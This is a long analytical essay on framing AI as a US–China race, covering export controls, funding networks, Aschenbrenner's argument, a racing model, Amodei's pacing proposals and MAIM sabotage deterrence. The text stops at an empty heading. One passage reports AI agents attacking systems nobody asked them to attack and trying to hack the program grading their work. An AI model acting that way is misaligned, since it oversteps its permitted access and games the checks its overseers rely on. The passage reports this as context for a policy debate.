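# AI as a race between the United States and China: the hawks and their critics

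## How Washington came to see AI as a race with China

Since about 2017, many American officials, executives and researchers have described artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between the United States and China. They believe the leading country will gain so much economic and military power that the United States must not come second. Administrations of both parties have acted on that belief by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, spending more on military AI and, lately, arguing against regulating AI companies at home.

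In this debate, a hawk is someone who believes the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and should use state power to do so. The term is neutral here. Many hawks, but not all, go further and see the competition as a race with a finish line and one winner.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods or services abroad without a government licence.

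Among the hawks, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies have to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations. President Trump put it more bluntly, in a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026): "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Graylin, a critic, summarizes the fullest form of the doctrine in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*: the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI, whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage, and the only rational course is to speed up at home while denying Beijing chips and technology. In 2017, almost nobody in Washington described AI in those terms.

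### China's 2017 plan and the American reaction

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The plan called for Chinese AI to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020 and for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of building a first-mover advantage.

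An American looking for a rival's declaration of intent could find one in the document, but it also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Long passages deal with an ageing population, public services and slowing growth. The planners presented themselves as latecomers, responding to developed countries that had already made AI part of their national strategy. The state did not start China's AI industry, either. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only just "lurching into motion".

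People in Washington remembered the 2030 date. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, cited the plan in November 2017 at a summit of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'* (2017), he expected the American lead to last five more years, after which China would catch up "extremely quickly". As He and Heeks recount in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, Washington had already been moving since 2011 from economic engagement with China towards balancing against its rise. In December 2017, the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor", and both parties soon adopted the language of "strategic competition". It is hard to say how much of the fear came from the plan and how much the plan simply gave a date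 to a fear that already existed.

The language became more warlike over the next year. In January 2018, *Risk 3*, a forecast for the consultancy Eurasia Group, listed a "global tech cold war" among the year's chief dangers (Bremmer and Kupchan 2018). The term "AI cold war" came from an October 2018 article in *Wired*, according to He and Heeks, whose title warned that such a war "Threatens Us All". They argue that while an AI "race" or "competition" can refer to industry and science, "arms race" and "cold war" make the rivalry a question of national security and so provide grounds for exceptional measures.

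Objections came almost at once, some of them from inside the security establishment. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the first version of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. They granted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing large ambitions. But they worried that talk of a race could itself do harm, because people who believe they are in one have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and governments that believe it are more likely to end up in conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise argues that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

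CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Schmidt, also published two dissents. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) argued that AI is more like the combustion engine than the battleship, so many countries would compete over its many uses and a two-sided face-off was unlikely. *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that "arms race" talk was wrong about where AI's risks lay and added new ones.

Other critics said Americans were overrating China. In a review of 62 academic publications on the subject, He and Heeks found this charge throughout the critical literature, often with a reminder of the Cold War's "bomber gap" and "missile gap", two Soviet leads that turned out not to exist. They cite one count of 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. Such figures show who was ahead at the time, but not the trend, which was what worried the hawks.

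### A commission with a budget in mind

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It delivered a 756-page report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021). Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division. All four companies sell computing to the government, and the commission would advise the government to buy much more of it.

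In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work gave the central finding, that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. They also called the rivalry "a values competition", citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad.

In NSCAI's *Final Report* the commissioners asked for, among other things:

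- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, with the vice president in charge;
- non-defence spending on AI research that would double each year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026;
- armed forces and intelligence agencies that would be "AI-ready" by 2025;
- a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips, with new factories on American soil;
- controls, coordinated with allies, on exports of the machines that make such chips.

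Schmidt and Work put the federal share of rebuilding chip manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion and called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment". They foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

The race the commissioners described in 2021 had no finish line. They wrote that it was "not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough, and their executive summary never mentions AGI. But they did hold that advances in AI "build on themselves" and reward whoever moves first, an early form of the later argument about AGI. They also wanted some arms control. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, but urged the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

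The commission closed later in 2021. Schmidt then founded and financed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit led by Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. It worked on the same subject with many of the same people, but without a deadline from Congress.

### People and money

A commission can only make recommendations, and its ideas become policy when people who hold them get jobs with some authority. The most detailed account of how that happened comes from opponents of the race framing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (who also wrote the 2018 warning), Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation involved in the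 events the article describes.

In October 2022, nineteen months after the commission reported, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer, following an investigation by *Wired*, traces the key work to a few people whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and sat on Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

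The release of ChatGPT a month later brought AGI into the argument. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among officials: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Schmidt's commission had recommended nothing similar three years earlier.

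Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded much of this network. The foundation's main concerns include global catastrophe. It funded CSET, the RAND Corporation, a large research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had earlier given $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

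These grants help explain how people with a fairly small set of ideas about AGI came to hold jobs in Washington, but they are poor evidence of motive. Foundations look for people who already share their concerns, so a grant to a think tank doesn't show that anyone there changed their mind to get it. Open Philanthropy doesn't sell chips or weapons, and it has funded both sides. Its money supported CSET and RAND, and also supports Transformer and the journalism centre where the article's author works. The ties to AI companies deserve more suspicion, since Anthropic argues for chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, but Anthropic's interests are little evidence of what Matheny or Buchanan believed.

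The best evidence of what officials believed is what they said in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a January 2025 passage in which two reporters at the news site Axios described their background conversations with Biden's senior staff. The staff had talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private, the reporters wrote, "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". This suggests that the threat from China wasn't a cover story, since people usually talk about a cover story more in public than in private.

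### What the companies gained

The evidence of self-interest is much stronger for the companies. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could match it only with billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". China's plan of that year was a public document about industry, applications and research, and none of its stated targets resembles a secret crash programme.

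Eight years later, OpenAI sent the White House its comments on the coming AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China in them, at least one with every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. One would expect an AI company to want the looser copyright limits even without competition from China.

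Defence technology firms that warned about China also had contracts to win. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepared data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and spy agencies, said the choice was "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale secured a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the name "American Dynamism" for its investments in start-ups that it thinks serve the national interest. They include Anduril, which builds autonomous drones and surveillance towers for the military. The firm benefits from such investments when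 Washington fears China, but its partners may also have made them because they fear China themselves. The investments alone don't show why they were made.

Technology companies and investors also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, who had courted the Chinese government in 2016, testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed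 the bill that September.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two more super PACs. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer how lobbying in Washington works: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

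The case against regulation could be right even if the people making it stand to benefit, so it needs an answer on its merits. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank on defence and nuclear strategy with no AI models to sell, makes a version of it (NIPP, 2026). It argues that if both countries signed an agreement to regulate AI, American courts would enforce it on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. It cites Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control as precedents. It also argues that a general slowdown would favour China, because China is behind in both foundation models and the hardware to run them.

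In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the domestic side of this reasoning. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead gained by going faster lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed adds more security than the loss of safeguards takes away. He disputes the first condition by citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. On the third, he argues that dropping the screening of DNA orders and the testing of models makes biological attack easier for everyone, including America's enemies.

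The second of these replies is the weakest, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules for older industries. The first can also support the hawks. If leads last only months, a hawk can answer that no month should be wasted, particularly if a short lead at the right moment proves decisive. Abiri also leaves NIPP's point about cheating mostly unanswered, since he is writing about rules that a country adopts for its own protection, whatever its rival does.

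Much depends on the size of the American lead. NIPP treats China's lag as a reason to refuse any slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues the opposite, that America can adopt safety rules without losing its lead because it has about ten times China's compute and the margin is growing. On that evidence, modest testing requirements seem unlikely to hand China the lead, though a long pause would be riskier.

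Schmidt's financial interests are hard to separate from his convictions. Some observers, according to He and Heeks, complain that he warned Washington about China and used those warnings to seek public money while pursuing connections and investments in China's own AI industry. Yet in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schmidt wrote that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete, and that the two countries need some continued collaboration alongside "selective decoupling". Someone promoting the threat only for profit would have little reason to call for limits or collaboration. The most likely explanation is that he believes in the competition and has also done business on both sides of it.

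### Trump's return and the two meanings of winning

Donald Trump took office again on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spy services and propaganda. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's backers said America would lose the race to China without it, but it did not become law, as Abiri records.

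America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its cover read "Winning the Race", and its first line described a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there remarked that its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it describes the kind of damage Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted in 2017.

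By then, "winning" had two meanings. For the officials around Biden, and for Anthropic, it meant reaching AGI first, or at least making sure that China did not. Several of Trump's advisers did not see the race as one to AGI. For David Sacks, the race is won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which makes it a contest for market share, won by selling American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That judgment was premature, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe.

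The two meanings lead to opposite policies on chips. If the prize is AGI, every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory helps China. But if the prize is market share, selling chips to Chinese companies helps the United States, because those companies become customers with less reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, naturally prefers the second view and has said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Some groups that don't sell chips also favor it. In *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames poorly communicated export controls for driving other countries to replace American suppliers with local ones.

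Traditional hawks were not persuaded. When the administration let Nvidia resume selling China its H20, a chip for AI data centres, the loudest protests came from Washington's own national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, has since argued that compute is China's "principal chokepoint" and that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. The Action Plan did not resolve the dispute. American factions are still fighting for control "from decision to decision", according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*

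## The argument for reaching superintelligence first, and its critics

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the central text for people who think the race is to AGI. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection", but described the essay as a useful guide to what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another.

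### Aschenbrenner's premises

1. **AGI is near.** The compute used in training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. On Aschenbrenner's comparison, that growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a bright high-school student in 2023. Another jump of the same size would come by about 2027.
2. **AI will then speed up AI research.** Companies could run millions of copies of an AGI as researchers, and get through a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.
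3. **The first state to get there gains a decisive strategic advantage.** He compared a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to the American coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991.
4. **China will compete, and will steal what it can.** It can build power stations and data centres quickly, and it can take the algorithms from American laboratories.
5. **A lead can be partly spent on safety.** A country that is well ahead can stop to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. A country that is barely ahead cannot.

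He drew three conclusions for policy. He argued that American laboratories had to protect their algorithms and trained models from foreign spies, because they were "basically handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP". The largest data centres had to be in the United States rather than the Gulf monarchies, which meant raising American electricity production by tens of per cent. The government would also have to step in, because he did not believe a start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected a state AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the existing companies.

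His forecasts about the technology have held up well. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey, taken the year before the essay, in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of that date have since moved much earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

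The claim that superintelligence would bring military dominance is much weaker. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to neutralise its missiles. Some analysts think a superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to wipe out any advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A hawk can fairly answer that no state should bet its survival on the optimistic forecasts being right. But this only shows that a state should avoid falling far behind, whereas Aschenbrenner needed to show that it should come first.

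### Two Manhattan Projects

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Its two specific requests to Congress were multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Neither request addresses alignment or protection against spies. Aschenbrenner wanted a state project partly so that somebody would have the authority to slow down at the dangerous moment, but the commission endorsed the race without including this reason for wanting a lead.

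The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and to train AI models there, so that research in fields such as energy and materials goes faster. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't set AGI as a goal or put the government in charge of the companies that are trying to build it.

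### How much safety a lead buys

The claim that should matter most to anyone worried about AI itself is that the leader in the race can use its lead to take precautions. This can be tested with a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

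A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, for enmity, is how much each side minds the other winning. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the rival can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so trying to overtake is worth *s* − Δ to the rival. If the rival holds back, the leader wins and the rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival will hold back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

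| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

So Aschenbrenner was right that a longer lead allows more safety, but halving the enmity allows exactly as much as doubling the lead. Hawks try to raise the lead, Δ, and internationalists, who hope for agreements between governments, try to lower the enmity, *e*. But one policy can change both. If denying China chips doubles both the American lead and the enmity, it allows the leader no more safety than before.

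The model measures the lead, Δ, relative to how far full precautions would set a team back, so a two-year lead is large if alignment takes six months and small if it takes ten years. The model also leaves out espionage, war and the possibility that the leading team is careless, all of which make a lead less valuable.

The formula of Armstrong and colleagues also poses a problem for the hawks, because it makes disaster more likely as the number of teams grows. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. The United States has several teams, and an American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory. A two-year national lead over China gives a company no room to slow down if an American competitor is two months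 behind. The companies would have to agree to slow down together, or someone would have to make them. Aschenbrenner's government project would have dealt with this by bringing the work under one authority.

### From entente to pacing

Dario Amodei has been trying to solve the same problem without a government project, and his position has changed a good deal in two years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he proposed an "entente" of democracies, with nearly all the emphasis on getting ahead. The democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would then use their lead to gain military superiority, while sharing AI's benefits with countries that joined them.

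After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now "even more existentially important". He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI would help to build better AI. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier. He has also argued that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use part of that time to work on safety.

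By September 2026 Amodei wanted to start spending. He had already signed a petition by AI company staff for tools to pace development, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared four days later. It gave two reasons for alarm, the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

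Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

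The second step deals with the American rivals, and a condition in the essay deals with China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He also hoped for "an extra year or two" for alignment research, which, without China's cooperation, would require a lead at least that long. The chip restrictions are meant to secure that lead. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls" into the same step. He also backed three chip-control bills then before Congress, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

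OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Trump did not, declaring that week, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with the president. However, the White House later drew up an accord with the companies that, by Amodei's account, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems to object much less to inspection than to a slowdown.

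Leavy's charge fits a unilateral halt better than it fits this plan, which forbids giving up more than the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce American progress by perhaps one or two per cent, and notes that even the campaign group Pause AI mainly wants an international pause under a treaty. Amodei's plan would reduce progress by more than that, and nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. A government that overestimated it could slow down too much and not notice until later.

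In the sequel, Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called this "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Two weeks is not much, but six weeks may be a large share of one company's lead, and a company can't keep giving up that much time alone. Amodei therefore proposed a law under which a government agency could block even an internal training run if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a former Goldman Sachs analyst's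 newsletter, points out that an essay by OpenAI's leaders that day also called for limits but didn't say who would enforce them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A rule that slows every company equally benefits the leader. This is a good reason to have a public agency set the pace, and in November Amodei asked for one. Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI risk, objects more fundamentally that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this makes others race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", but thinks a leader can pull the others towards better practices.

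In November he still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". A week later he said he would support one if it were global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet those conditions.

### The case against racing

Critics of Aschenbrenner and Amodei often accept their premises but deny that racing follows from them. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue this most directly in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, they argue, then China has a strong reason to attack before America gets it, and America has the same reason to attack China. The race therefore becomes more dangerous as the argument for it becomes more convincing. Bauschard applies this point to Amodei's plan, in which an overwhelming American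 lead is meant to provide a margin of safety. He argues that such a lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out, and cites a warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan while they still could.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasonable reply to their argument. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop, and attacking a nuclear power over some data centres would be very frightening. But Rendall and colleagues add that Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that an intelligence explosion visible from abroad might push leaders to accept a similar risk. They note that Aschenbrenner seems to have assumed that China would let America reach superintelligence and then either accept its terms or be defeated in a war with acceptable losses.

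Safety researchers objected more to Aschenbrenner's confidence about alignment. Mowshowitz took the essay's forecasts seriously in 2024 but thought Aschenbrenner far too optimistic that researchers could solve alignment in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, agreed that it might come soon but drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should stop anyone from building it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds it. Aschenbrenner answered that alignment is solvable and that a lead gives time to solve it. That depends on the leading country using the time for alignment, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

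An American victory could also threaten democracy at home. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* describes Amodei's fear that AI could support a global dictatorship with total surveillance and billions of armed drones. Katzke and Futerman answer that a small group of Americans in sole control of superintelligence might also be able to escape elections and courts. Hawks can say that American institutions give better odds of avoiding this than the Communist Party does. That is true today, but it is hard to know how well those institutions would survive such a concentration of power.

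Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote the triple-risk paper with a third author, made the cost-benefit case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They think racers exaggerate the benefits of winning, since the losers may keep enough nuclear weapons, or steal enough technology, to avoid domination. They also think racers underrate the risks, because haste and secrecy leave safety researchers less time and less chance to work together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

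Whether the two countries can agree not to race depends on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that neither raced and races only because it fears the other will. Assurance can solve a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma. In the hawks' favor, a government that can't check what its rival is doing will behave much the same in either game. So the critics have a strong case that racing is worse than a verified agreement, but a weaker one that it is worse than restraint based on trust alone.

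### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a way to stop a bid for dominance without relying much on trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both spent years warning Washington about China. The paper opposed an AGI Manhattan Project, arguing that China would not remain passive while America built one.

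In its place, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals must expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the AI. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, move on to overt cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each state knows this, none makes the attempt. The three thought this already roughly described the situation. They wanted governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building large data centres away from cities.

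They worry about officials who would rather risk extinction than lose. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". In the racing model, this is an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their calculations. A rival with that much enmity prefers disaster to defeat, and threats of sabotage are one of the few things that might restrain it.

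Critics question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can wait to retaliate until after a nuclear attack, but it would have to detect a rival's bid for superintelligence early enough to sabotage it before it succeeded. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal did not yet meet the conditions for deterrence, and that states would need to draw clearer lines earlier. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned whether the scheme would bring stability. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that cyberattacks may only delay a project. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

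Events in 2026 give the critics some support. AI that automates AI research is the obvious place to draw the line, and Amodei says companies across the industry have begun to cross it. They did so gradually, so there was no single day when a rival could say the bid for dominance had started. Meanwhile, in September, Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and the two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents. Covert sabotage could have gone unreported, but a secret attack does little to deter the next attempt.

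## Keeping advanced chips from China

When hawks talk about America's lead, they mostly mean a lead in compute, and they rely on export controls to keep it. Containment, the strategy of slowing Chinese AI by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, can work only because so few companies make either. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds them. The United States can restrict these foreign companies' sales through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require a licence to sell a chip made abroad with American technology.

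China is strong in most of what AI needs other than chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China had added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, and that it "meaningfully lags only on compute". Chhabra, the former Biden adviser, was by then Anthropic's head of national security. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American output was perhaps a hundred times China's. He said that without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories struggle to mass-produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018.

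### How the threshold works

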